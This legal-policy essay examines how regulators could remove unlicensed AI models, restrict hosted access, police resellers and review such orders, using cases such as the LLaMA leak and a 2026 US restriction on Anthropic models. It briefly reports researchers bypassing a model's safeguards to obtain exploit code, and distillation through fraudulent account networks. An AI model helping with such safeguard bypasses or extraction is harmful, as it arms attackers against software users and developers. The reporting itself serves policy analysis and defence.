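The audit's search of GitHub also suggests a way to find software that depends on a restricted model. Of the 194,674 projects whose Python files contained a model's name, 167,959 loaded a model. A regulator could run the same search for A's model and notify the projects' owners. The search would miss most commercial software, because companies usually keep their code private.

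A cloud company can switch off the machines that run C's service and freeze its storage within minutes. But it may not know which customers have A's model, since it doesn't normally look inside their files and can't read them if the customer holds the encryption key. Scanning every customer's private storage for the model file's hash would be a serious intrusion, and anyone could evade the scan by changing a single byte of the file. The regulator should use A's list of buyers and the hub's records to name the accounts it wants frozen.

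### Three buyers or the whole internet

Suppose A has sold its weights to three companies, and each has a 95% chance of deleting every copy. The chance that all three do so is about 86%. If 10,000 people have downloaded the model from a hub and 99% of them delete it, 100 people still have it, and any of them can post it again.

Meta's LLaMA model shows how quickly a case can go from the first kind to the second. Meta announced it in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted a torrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. People who download a torrent also send pieces of the file to others, so there is no central server to switch off.

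Meta sent copyright takedown notices, and GitHub removed a popular program for downloading LLaMA's weights. The program's author disputed that Meta had any copyright in the weights. His objection was at least plausible, for the reasons Henderson and Lemley give, so a licensing statute should create its own takedown notice instead of relying on copyright. The torrent kept working. Within weeks, hobbyists were running LLaMA on laptops and researchers had published fine-tuned versions. The developers of one, Vicuna, posted only the differences between their weights and LLaMA's, which anyone with a copy of LLaMA could add to it to reconstruct Vicuna. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use, and the restriction on the original LLaMA soon mattered much less.

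Miqu-70B was leaked later, in January 2024, by an employee of one of Mistral's customers. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and suggested on the model's page that the uploader give credit, but did not demand that the hub remove the model. Other users soon published merged versions. A developer that doesn't mind a leak will not ask for the model to be removed, so hubs should have to act on the regulator's notice without waiting for the developer to complain.

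### Holders abroad

A regulator can post a letter to a company in another country, but the company may be free to ignore it. Formal delivery through a treaty can take months, and a regulator's order may not qualify, because the main treaty on serving court papers, the Hague Service Convention, covers only civil and commercial matters. The 2019 Hague convention on recognising foreign judgments expressly excludes administrative matters.

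Courts have also traditionally refused to enforce another country's public laws. In 1978 New Zealand sued in London to recover a Maori carving that a dealer had exported without permission. The New Zealand statute provided that illegally exported objects "shall be forfeited", but the House of Lords held in 1983 that forfeiture took effect only if officials seized the object. Officials had not seized the carving, so New Zealand lost. A statute that declares model weights forfeited could fail abroad in the same way.

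A regulator can still succeed if the foreign company wants to keep doing business in its country. In January 2025, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) ordered the Singapore branch of the Chinese payment company Alipay to destroy a model. According to PIPC (2025), the Korean payment service Kakao Pay had sent Alipay its users' data without proper consent. Alipay used the data to build a model that scored whether a customer had enough money to cover purchases in Apple's App Store. Kakao Pay sent data on about 16 million people in 2018 to build the model, and its daily transfers from June 2019 to May 2024 covered about 40 million people.

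*South Korea redefines privacy accountability with Alipay as test case* (Lee and Swift, 2025) calls the order a rare cross-border enforcement move. *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026) reports that Kakao Pay challenged its own penalty in a Seoul court and lost, but that case was not about the order against Alipay. Neither the PIPC nor Alipay appears to have published any evidence that the model is gone. The PIPC does follow up its orders. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission announced Worldcoin's implementation of corrective orders following inspections* reports that companies had carried out, or at least submitted a plan to carry out, 211 of 222 orders from the second half of 2025. The order against Alipay predates that period.

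Alipay also had less reason to keep its model than B would. The model needed fresh data about each customer, and Kakao Pay had stopped sending that data eight months before the order. B's weights, by contrast, will work as long as B has a computer to run them.

If a foreign holder has nothing to lose in the regulator's country, the regulator has to act against companies that help people find or use the model. In a comparable Canadian case, Equustek, a maker of networking equipment, accused a former distributor of using its trade secrets to build a competing product. The distributor left Canada and continued to sell online from an unknown location. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order for Google to remove the distributor's websites from its search results worldwide. A federal court in California then blocked enforcement of the order in the United States.

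Under the Canadian approach, a court could order an international hub to remove A's model for everyone, not just for visitors from one country. A court in the hub's home country might issue a conflicting ruling, and the order would not affect an independent mirror in a country whose government refuses to help. The regulator could ask search engines and domestic hubs to remove links to the mirror. It could also ask internet providers to block the site, but anyone can get round a block with software costing a few dollars. The best solution is an agreement between regulators to act on each other's notices within a day, at least for the most dangerous models.

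### What happens to B, C and E

B is the easiest to deal with because A's records identify it. On the first day, B's cloud company freezes its storage and B stops selling the model. B then names C, submits its inventory, and deletes the original weights and its fine-tuned version, except for any copy it has sealed for an appeal. If B has moved a copy to a data centre abroad, a court can still order B to delete it, because B is within the court's jurisdiction.

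C may have more copies than it realises. A service running on 20 machines could have 20 copies of the weights, plus a few compressed versions from old experiments. If the law gives C a wind-down period for D's hospitals, C should keep only the copies on the machines that serve them and delete the rest. Its cloud company should confirm the date the last machine shut down.

E will probably keep its copy, because the regulator may never learn that E exists. If E was logged in to the hub, it will get an email with simple instructions for deleting the file. If it wasn't, the regulator could ask an internet provider to identify it, but doing that for 10,000 hobbyists would be a waste of time. E's copy matters more if E tries to share it. The hub would block the identical file, and its account records would show who tried to post it.

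### Whether removal is worth the effort

Critics can fairly argue that takedown rules are pointless once a model's weights are on the internet. Nobody recalled LLaMA's weights, and the people most determined to misuse a model are the least likely to delete it. On this view, the rules burden honest companies without changing what dishonest ones do.

The legal restriction on LLaMA affected companies even though anyone could get the leaked weights. MosaicML advertised its MPT-7B model, released in May 2023, as one that businesses could use, unlike LLaMA. Other developers trained their own versions of LLaMA from scratch to offer the weights under a permissive licence. They would have had much less reason to do so if businesses had been happy to build products on leaked weights. Large companies have auditors, insurers and customers who ask about the models they use, and few such companies would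 risk a lawsuit to save the price of a lawful model.

Hardware also limits how widely a copy can be used. One person can run a compressed version of a 400-billion-weight model slowly on an expensive desktop computer, but serving thousands of customers takes data-centre chips, which most companies rent. If 10 million people use A's model through commercial services and 20,000 run their own copies, shutting down the services would cut off 99.8% of users. That would be a large benefit if the worry is that the model gives bad medical advice, or that A and its customers are profiting from an illegal product.

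Shutting down services that offer the model helps much less if the worry is a biological weapon. If 50 people want to use the model to build one and 40 of them already have a copy, shutting down every service would stop ten at most. A regulator should still take the files down, since some would-be attackers haven't downloaded the model yet. But for models that pose this risk, it should spend most of its money before the weights get out, by inspecting how A and its buyers store them and by making sure that hubs can act on a notice at any hour.

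## Restricting hosted access and its resale

Taking down files can't stop people from using a model over a network. D has only hosted access, so the regulator has to order C to stop answering D's queries. C can comply at once, and D can't secretly keep running the model, as B could with its file.

An access order also affects far more people at once. When B deletes its weights, C can keep running its own copy, but when C switches off its service, all its customers lose the model. C still has the weights and could restart the service the next day, so an access order should come with a freeze on C's copies. Customers also keep the answers they have already collected, which may be all that a distiller needs.

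### The companies between the model and its users

C is the operator, the company that runs the model, but it may not deal directly with users. C probably rents its machines from a cloud company. It may also let authorised resellers sell access to their own customers. Large cloud companies often resell access to well-known models, and the developer may then see little or nothing of the requests, as CNAS points out. Routing services such as OpenRouter can add another intermediary between C and the user.

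| Party | In the example | What it normally knows | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | C | Its own accounts, and the questions they send | The whole service or one account |
| Cloud company | Rents machines to C | C's name and bills | C's machines |
| Authorised reseller | Sells access to C's service | Who its customers are | Its own customers |
| Application maker | D | Which hospitals use its software | The software, or the feature that needs the model |
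| End user | Hospital staff | Often not which model they are using | Their own use |

C can end everyone's access, but it may know very little about the end users. If a reseller serves 300 companies through one account, C can't keep the service running for a hospital among them while cutting off the other 299 unless the reseller labels each customer's requests. An order that bars only some people from using a model is therefore much harder to obey than one that bars everyone.

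### The order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government restricted access to two of Anthropic's models. No authority appears to have found that Anthropic built either one unlawfully, so the case shows how an access restriction works, but not how a regulator would punish a breach.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They shared an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

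Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which is based on a copy of the letter, reports that Anthropic would need a licence before giving foreign nationals access to either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the restriction covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

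Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An IP address may suggest someone is in Texas, but it can't show whether they are a US citizen. The company therefore disabled both models for everyone, including the Americans the order allowed to use them. Its other models stayed available.

The government relaxed the order in two steps. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, or to a list of named organisations and their foreign employees. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter. The law firm Mayer Brown notes that the letter left the requirement for Fable 5 in place, so the model with fewer safeguards returned first. A plausible reason is that officials could vet a short list of organisations but not the general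 public.

On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to the public on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Some accounts wrongly date the return to 30 June, when the licence requirement ended. Access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft had to be restored separately. Mythos 5 was back for a set of US organisations, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners.

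It is unclear how much danger the shutdown prevented. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks also said that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

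Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the evidence. But if Anthropic is right, attackers lost very little, because they could easily have switched to another model. Defenders also lost access, and CEPA, a think tank, argues that the order hurt them. Before restricting access to a model because of its abilities, a regulator should test whether other models on the market have them too. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether Commerce had done this.

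Anthropic's eventual fix was much narrower than the shutdown. The company trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says this blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but also stops more harmless programming requests than before. If a model's problem is one dangerous ability, a filter like this may achieve most of what a shutdown would. It wouldn't cure a breach such as A's, because a filtered model still has no licence.

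### Whether remote use is an export

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell a particular company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation, and the government normally doesn't publish the letter. Commerce had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. A worldwide ban covering every foreigner was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

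The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and didn't need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review export licence applications, according to S&P Global (2026). Commerce could therefore forbid access by itself within a day, while a company applying for a licence would have to wait for several departments to review its application.

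The letter applied inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. Suppose a Canadian engineer works in Seattle on a temporary visa. Showing her controlled blueprints counts as exporting them to Canada. If she became a permanent resident of the United States, the rule would no longer apply to her.

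Commerce relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) confirms that Lutnick cited this risk. The risk might justify blocking users linked to those services, but it's hard to see how it justifies blocking a law firm in Toronto.

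The main legal dispute is whether using a model over a network is an export. Rozenshtein thinks a control on weights would be the easiest to defend, since the weights are the technology itself. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer asks the model a question, so such a control would not affect ordinary users. It would apply to foreign employees who handle the weights, some of whom might be the researchers needed to fix the problem.

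The government could argue instead that some answers are exports. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and instructions for building a controlled hacking tool might qualify. That would be a good reason to block those instructions, but not to stop a foreigner from getting help with a spreadsheet. To justify the broader restriction, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the two kinds of request.

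Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a third argument, that giving customers access to a model may amount to releasing it if they can reproduce its abilities by collecting its answers, a process called distillation. The essay finds this a considerable stretch. BIS explained in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see how answering a foreigner's questions could be a deemed export when giving them a program they might reverse engineer is not.

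BIS's advice also supports the critics. BIS issued three opinions on cloud services between 2009 and 2014. The earliest treated cloud computing as outside the regulations, provided that the company doesn't export controlled software or technology (DeButts, 2014). A later one considered software that customers use in the cloud without downloading it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2014). Mayer Brown takes the three opinions together to mean that such remote use is not an export, and notes that they were still on the BIS website after the June letter. Ten days before that letter, CNAS had written that BIS did not treat access to a hosted model as a controlled item.

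In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. House members presumably thought BIS lacked that power. The critics seem to have the better argument, at least about a ban on all foreign users.

No court appears to have ruled on the question. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but its customer Legion LegalTech, a legal software company with employees in Canada, filed a complaint in Washington on 23 June, according to The Next Web (2026). The company claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, as quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, which made the case much less urgent.

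A licensing statute can avoid this dispute by regulating access directly. It should forbid anyone who has received notice to provide a restricted model's answers to other people, wherever the weights are. C would have to stop serving anyone without an exemption, and nobody would need to decide whether an answer had crossed a border. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted to block Fable 5 for Americans too, and used a rule about foreigners because they knew Anthropic would have to block everyone to comply. If so, they used nationality as a pretext because export law gave them no better option.

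### Unauthorised resale

Some resellers have no permission from the operator. They obtain accounts under false identities, or use other people's, and charge customers to send requests through them. Many of those customers just want a model that isn't available in their country, such as Claude in China, where Anthropic does not sell access. But a developer that wants to distil a model can buy access in the same way, and the operator sees only the reseller's accounts.

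Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. These are Anthropic's own figures, and it has a commercial interest in action against its competitors.

If the figures are right, each account averaged only about 670 exchanges. A busy programmer could send that many in a month or two, so honest customers would be the first to reach any per-account limit low enough to stop such a campaign. Anthropic says it found the campaigns by looking for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and requests that arrived at the same time. Some resellers also mix distillation requests with ordinary ones, so closing their accounts may cut off people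 who only wanted help with their code.

Independent evidence is limited. CNAS researchers scanned the internet for two programs that resellers use to share out access, and found unusually many copies in Hong Kong and Singapore. They also report that the top reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping sites had made more than 50,000 transactions. These findings are good evidence that the market exists, but they show little about how much of the trade is used for distillation, because the programs also have lawful uses and most of the buyers could be students.

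CNAS also found a reseller that lists a "ban cost" among its normal business expenses. The reseller evidently expects operators to close its accounts and charges its customers accordingly. IAPS points out that resellers earn more as they pass on more requests. They therefore have little reason to turn away a distiller, who is likely to be their best customer.

Blocking a reseller who uses a stolen account can also cut off the account's owner. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold access to OpenAI's models using credentials stolen from Microsoft's customers. People had used the service to make sexual deepfakes without their subjects' consent. If someone stole the credentials of D, a hospital supplier, C would see many suspicious requests from D's account. Closing the account would stop the thief but also switch off D's software.

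The U.S. Senate's *BLADE Act* (2026) would cover resellers as well as the companies that extract a model's abilities. It defines a "fraudulent account network provider" as a foreign person that "knowingly and intentionally" creates, obtains, maintains, sells, brokers or otherwise provides access to the kinds of account it describes. This would include someone who introduces buyers to sellers but never opens an account. Because the definition requires intent, it would exclude a routing service deceived by a company extracting a model's abilities. It would probably also exclude a service that avoids asking who its customers are, which is harder to justify.

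The definition covers only foreigners, because the bill is about sanctions. A reseller incorporated in Delaware could run the same business without counting as a fraudulent account network provider, though it might still be committing fraud under existing law. A licensing statute should cover domestic resellers too, and should treat a commercial reseller as knowing anything that a basic check of its customers would have revealed.

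### What the controls stop and what they cost

An operator can make access harder to abuse before any order arrives, and can make a shutdown less harmful once it does.

| Control | What it stops | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Cheap false accounts | Stolen and borrowed accounts | Privacy, and honest users who fail the check |
| Limits on resale | Chains in which nobody knows the customer | Resellers who ignore the rules | Paperwork for honest resellers |
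| Notice to application makers | Software failing without warning | Deliberate misuse | Some extra time for abusers |
| Staged shutdown | Harm to patients and others who depend on the service | Misuse by customers who keep access | Planning, and a longer period of use |

**Identity checks** make abuse more expensive. Suppose a usable false account costs $5 without a check and $50 with one. A network of 20,000 accounts would then cost $1 million instead of $100,000. That would deter a small fraudster, but not a developer that hopes to save $100 million on training. If C had two million users, checking them at $2 each would cost it $4 million, nearly as much as it pays B for the model each year. Even if only 1% of honest users failed the check, C would turn away 20,000 people.

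Checks make more sense for customers who want large volumes or especially dangerous abilities. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says fraudsters exploited most. After the June order it also changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. A licensing regime should rarely need this information, because what a customer does, such as running a hospital or distilling models, matters far more than the nationality of its staff.

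**Limits on resale** should ensure that someone can identify each customer. C could require resellers to get its permission, verify their business customers and forbid any further resale of raw access. Each reseller would label requests with a code unique to the customer. C could then see, for example, that customer 418 had sent a million similar mathematics problems, and block it without learning its name. The regulator could get the name from the reseller if necessary.

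This would preserve most of the privacy that cloud companies promise their customers. It would not stop a reseller from lying to C, but such a reseller would be easier to spot if all honest resellers used codes. IAPS wants the US standards agency, NIST, to develop minimum standards for access controls and monitoring, mainly to help smaller companies that lack the expertise to design their own. A regulator could make such standards a condition of an operator's licence.

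**Notice to application makers** gives them time to replace the model. The notice has to list every name customers can use to reach the model, because software often uses a nickname such as "latest" instead of a version number. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies in June to search for such references, including those hidden in a supplier's product. A company might not have known that it used Fable 5 if its software switched automatically to the newest model.

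Notice also gives distillers a reason to hurry, so C should limit each customer to close to its normal volume as soon as the notice goes out. If D usually sends 40,000 requests a day, a limit of 50,000 would still cover a busy Monday at the hospitals. The same policy would stop a new account from sending two million requests before the deadline.

**A staged shutdown** removes the riskiest access first. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government lacks proportionate remedies and so resorts to blunt ones. In the first hour, C could close new accounts and cut off resellers that can't identify their customers. Its general customers might keep access for three days, and D's hospitals for up to 90. If D accounts for 2% of C's traffic, C would end 98% of the use within three days while the hospitals kept their access.

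Staging works only if C has sorted its customers in advance, because it can't do so in 90 minutes on a Friday evening. Staging also does little good if the remaining customers could misuse the model, so C should restrict D's account to the types of question the hospital software sends. An attacker who stole D's credentials could then ask about drug interactions but not about viruses.

### What D should settle with C beforehand

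C should keep a list of customers whose sudden loss of access could injure someone, with a telephone number for each that a person answers at night. It should give each of these customers separate credentials and rehearse switching off everyone else. A regulator could inspect the list when it licenses the service. This would stop C from calling every large customer essential after an order arrives.

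D needs to negotiate its position before it signs, because it will have very little bargaining power during a shutdown. Its contract should answer these questions:

- Does C run the model itself, or does it buy access from another company that could be cut off first?
- How soon must C tell D about an order or a credible accusation, and will it send D a copy if the law allows?
- Is D on the list of essential customers, and what records must it provide to stay there?
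- May C switch D to a different model automatically, or must it ask first?
- Will C telephone before it suspends D's account over suspicious traffic, and how quickly can it issue new credentials if a thief has used the old ones?
- Must D find out who its end users are? A hospital may be willing to confirm that they are clinical staff, but not to hand over their nationalities.
- Who pays while the service is off? If D had paid $600,000 for a year, the 19 days that Fable 5 was unavailable would have been worth about $31,000, and replacing the model in a hurry could cost far more.
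- Can D download its settings and past test results before access ends, so that it can compare a replacement with the old model?

No promise from C can override a lawful order, and most commercial contracts excuse a supplier when the government forbids it to perform. D should therefore ask for a refund and practical help, which C can still provide. D should also choose a backup that uses an unrelated model. A company that bought Fable 5 from Anthropic and kept an Amazon account as a backup would have lost access to the model through both on 12 June.

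## Reviewing, curing and lifting a restriction

D's backup model may have to run for months, because challenging a restriction takes time and D may have no right to challenge it. A licensing regime needs a way to correct mistakes and end restrictions that no longer serve a purpose. Its rules must also specify whether A can cure its breach by getting a licence late.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. Congress that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend dangerous models, has a detailed timetable for review. Representative Trahan may advance her rewrite of the bill without her Republican co-author, according to a report that Lau and colleagues cite. The timetable in the July version is still a useful template for a licensing statute, although it gives most of the rights to the developer.

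### A calendar for an emergency order

The Secretary can start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Normally the developer first gets notice, a chance to respond and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent to wait, the Secretary can skip this step but must explain why in writing and soon afterwards offer the developer a chance to fix the problem.

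Suppose the Secretary serves A with a provisional order on 1 March 2027. A asks for a hearing on the last possible day, and the Secretary uses all the time the bill allows.

| Deadline | Step | If nobody acts in time |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March (10 days) | A applies for a hearing | The Secretary can issue a final order without one |
| 10 April (30 days later) | The Secretary holds the hearing and decides | The Secretary can't issue a final order until there is a decision |
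| Before 15 April (45 days after service) | The Secretary issues a final order | The provisional order lapses, and a second one needs materially different facts |
| Before 13 July (90 days after a final order on 14 April) | The Secretary renews the order on new findings | The final order lapses |
| Before 11 October | The Secretary renews it again | The renewed order lapses |

A faster hearing shortens the provisional stage. If the Secretary decided on 20 March, the provisional order would lapse on 27 March unless a final order replaced it. At the hearing, the Secretary must give A all the information the order is based on and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence", and it lets the Secretary choose the hearing officer.

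A can also apply to the Secretary to have the order rescinded. The Secretary must answer an application made on 1 June by 15 June, but the bill sets no consequence for missing this 14-day deadline. The Secretary must lift the order if A has met the conditions stated in the order, or if the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. After a refusal, the Secretary can summarily reject another application unless it relies substantially on new facts.

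Automatic expiry suits an emergency, since it forces officials to check whether the danger still exists. It suits a licensing breach less well, because A's model will still be unlicensed after 90 days. A licensing statute should let temporary holds expire automatically, but keep final restrictions in force until the regulator licenses the model or lifts the restriction. It should also require a review every year, so that officials can't forget a restriction.

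### Court review and penalties

No court could review a provisional order before the Secretary issued a final one, unless the claim was that the emergency power itself was unconstitutional. A might therefore have to stop using its model for 45 days without any judge considering the evidence. After a final order, A could sue only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court would have to set a schedule within 10 days, but the order would stay in force unless the judge suspended it. A would have 30 days to appeal the judgment.

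The judge could set aside a final order that was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. In practice, the judge would ask whether the Secretary considered the important evidence and gave a sensible explanation, even if the judge would have decided differently. Judges are also cautious about questioning national security claims. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Judicial Review of Pretextual National Security Rationales* (2026) finds little case law on how to reconcile this caution with ordinary review. It also finds that courts are reaffirming their power to examine officials' reasons, after the administration gave little explanation for actions such as stopping work on offshore wind farms.

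Congress can probably restrict review in this way. *Supreme Court Emphasizes That Threshold Questions Can Reshape Regulatory Litigation*, a note by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, cites the immigration decision *Mullins* as a case in which a statute limited the usual right to challenge an agency.

Anyone who violates an order that binds them would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. If A ignored a provisional order for 45 days, it could owe $450 million. C pays B $5 million a year, so its maximum penalty for a single day would be twice its annual fee. A wilful violation would also be a crime, with a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison.

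A defendant couldn't avoid these penalties by arguing that the final order was invalid, because the bill bars courts from reopening that issue in enforcement cases. The Supreme Court accepted a similar rule for wartime price controls in *Yakus v. United States* (1944), because the defendants had another adequate way to challenge the controls. That reasoning would apply to A if A had ignored its right to sue. Applying it to B would be much less fair if B first learned of the order after the deadline for challenging it.

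The provisional stage is more vulnerable to legal challenge. In *Ex parte Young* (1908), the Supreme Court held that a state can't make penalties so heavy that nobody dares to test a law in court. A could make the same objection to the first 45 days. The government could reply that A gets a hearing within 40 days and a judge can review the order later. That may justify the delay in a real emergency, but a licensing regulator that wants to restrict a harmless model has no good reason to keep A out of court for so long.

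### What B, C and D could do

Only the developer has the right to receive notice, be heard and apply for rescission. B and C would therefore depend on A, which already has its $40 million and may not want to pay lawyers to defend a model it has sold. A might also be bankrupt, or might agree to stop using the model in exchange for a smaller fine.

Once the order was final, B could try to sue on its own behalf. The clause on the Washington court covers any civil action seeking review, not just those brought by developers, and American administrative law generally lets people sue over agency decisions that harm them. B could also ask the court to declare that the order doesn't bind a mere customer. If B instead kept selling the model and waited for the government to sue, it could still make that argument, but if it lost, it would owe a penalty for every day it had kept selling.

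D is in a weaker position because it needs the service, but the order is against somebody else's model. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued in June 2026, was in much the same situation. The Next Web reported that Legion asked the judge to cancel the government's order and planned to seek an injunction. Legion said that each day without Fable 5 reduced its chances of survival (Thubron, *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*). It withdrew its claims after the government lifted the restriction (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*), so the case did not establish what rights a customer has.

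That restriction lasted only 18 days. If it had been a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, it would have ended before a court could hear most of Legion's claims. The Act would also stop officials from using other powers to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but only the developer could sue under that clause.

A licensing statute should give anyone ordered to stop using or delete a model their own right of review. B's ten days to apply should start when B gets notice, even if A got notice weeks earlier. The regulator could hear all the challenges together and accept only written arguments from downloaders like E, so that 10,000 of them couldn't delay the case for years. D should be able to ask for more time to switch and give evidence about its hospitals, but it knows too little about how A trained the model to dispute the breach.

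### Putting a breach right afterwards

Under the FRONTIER Act, an order must describe any change that would remove the danger. A could, for example, add a safeguard and ask the Secretary to lift the order. After a licensing breach, that wouldn't be enough, because the regulator would also have to grant a licence late, perhaps with conditions on who may use the model.

The UK's National Security and Investment Act voids some takeovers completed without approval, but the government can later make them valid through a procedure called retrospective validation. The buyer can apply, as can anyone else materially affected, such as a lender. Once the government accepts the application, it has 30 working days to validate the takeover or call it in for a full review. If it learns of the takeover without an application, it must do one or the other within six months. Even after validation, the buyer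 may still face a penalty for completing the takeover too early. The government received only 15 such applications in the year to March 2023, out of 866 notifications.

German export law makes an unlicensed transaction valid from the start if officials license it later, but protects rights that others acquired in the meantime. An AI statute should also let a late licence validate earlier sales to good-faith holders. Otherwise, B would have to delete its file and buy an identical one, and only A might benefit.

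A late licence shouldn't revive a contract that B has already cancelled and take away B's refund. Nor should it help a buyer that knew about the breach. The licence should cover only the models that the regulator has assessed. A's licence could normally cover a quantized copy, but B's fine-tuning may have removed safeguards in A's original, so B's version might need its own tests.

Conditions can't cure a leak of model weights. A developer could promise to monitor its users, but that promise has no effect on someone who runs a copy of the model at home. If the weights are already on a model hub, the regulator should validate that release only if it would have let the public download the model without conditions.

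Making a breach easy to cure also weakens the incentive to apply for a licence before launch. Suppose applying on time would delay a launch by six months and cost the developer $30 million. If the developer could launch at once, get a licence later and pay a $5 million fine, it would have little reason to apply on time. But if the fine were always enormous, a developer that had already broken the rule would have a strong reason to hide the breach.

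A statute could set the fine at $80 million and reduce it to $35 million for developers that report themselves. If the regulator caught half of the developers that didn't report, hiding a breach would cost A $40 million on average, compared with $35 million for reporting it and $30 million for applying first. A would do best to apply first, and a developer already in breach would do best to report it. These figures assume the regulator can estimate the chance of detection, which it usually can't do well, so it should err on the side of higher fines. It should also never decide a late application faster than one that arrived on time.

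When the regulator lifts a restriction, it should tell everyone it told about the restriction, starting with the hubs and cloud companies, because a model isn't really back on the market if hubs still block its hash. B should get back any sealed copy. The regulator should also publish the reason for the decision, because buyers need to know whether A eventually passed the tests or officials ran out of time.

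### Speech

American developers will probably argue that model weights are speech and that a licensing rule is a prior restraint, a rule that stops people from speaking until an official approves. Courts are generally hostile to prior restraints.

The best precedents for developers are about encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. An essay on the legal website Lawfare says the State Department refused permission for both the source code and his academic paper, and a district court held that both were speech. In 1999 an appeals court agreed about the source code. It objected that officials had too much discretion and that the rules lacked firm time limits and court review. The court later withdrew this opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and no new ruling followed.

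In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court heard the case of a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but accepted that the government may have more freedom to regulate what the code does.

These cases help A less than they seem to, because people write and read source code but not weights. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Their analysis is a starting point, since Mark (2025) acknowledges in the project's summary page, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, that the topic is outside the supervising institute's expertise.

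Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* similarly argues that limits on passing on weights target what the weights do rather than what they express. Courts have upheld such limits even for source code, as in 2001, when an appeals court upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. An opposing Lawfare essay argues that language models are models of expression and have a strong claim to the highest level of protection, under which the government must show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The first view seems better for a rule on weights, but the Supreme Court has not decided the issue.

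Even if weights are partly expressive, a restriction could survive under *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld a protester's conviction for burning his draft card. *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?*, by the free-speech group FIRE, explains that under this test the law must further an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and must limit expression no more than that interest requires. A ban on transferring unlicensed weights could well pass, but a ban on publishing research about the model would be much harder to defend. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat secrecy rules for AI research as classic prior restraints, which are presumed unconstitutional.

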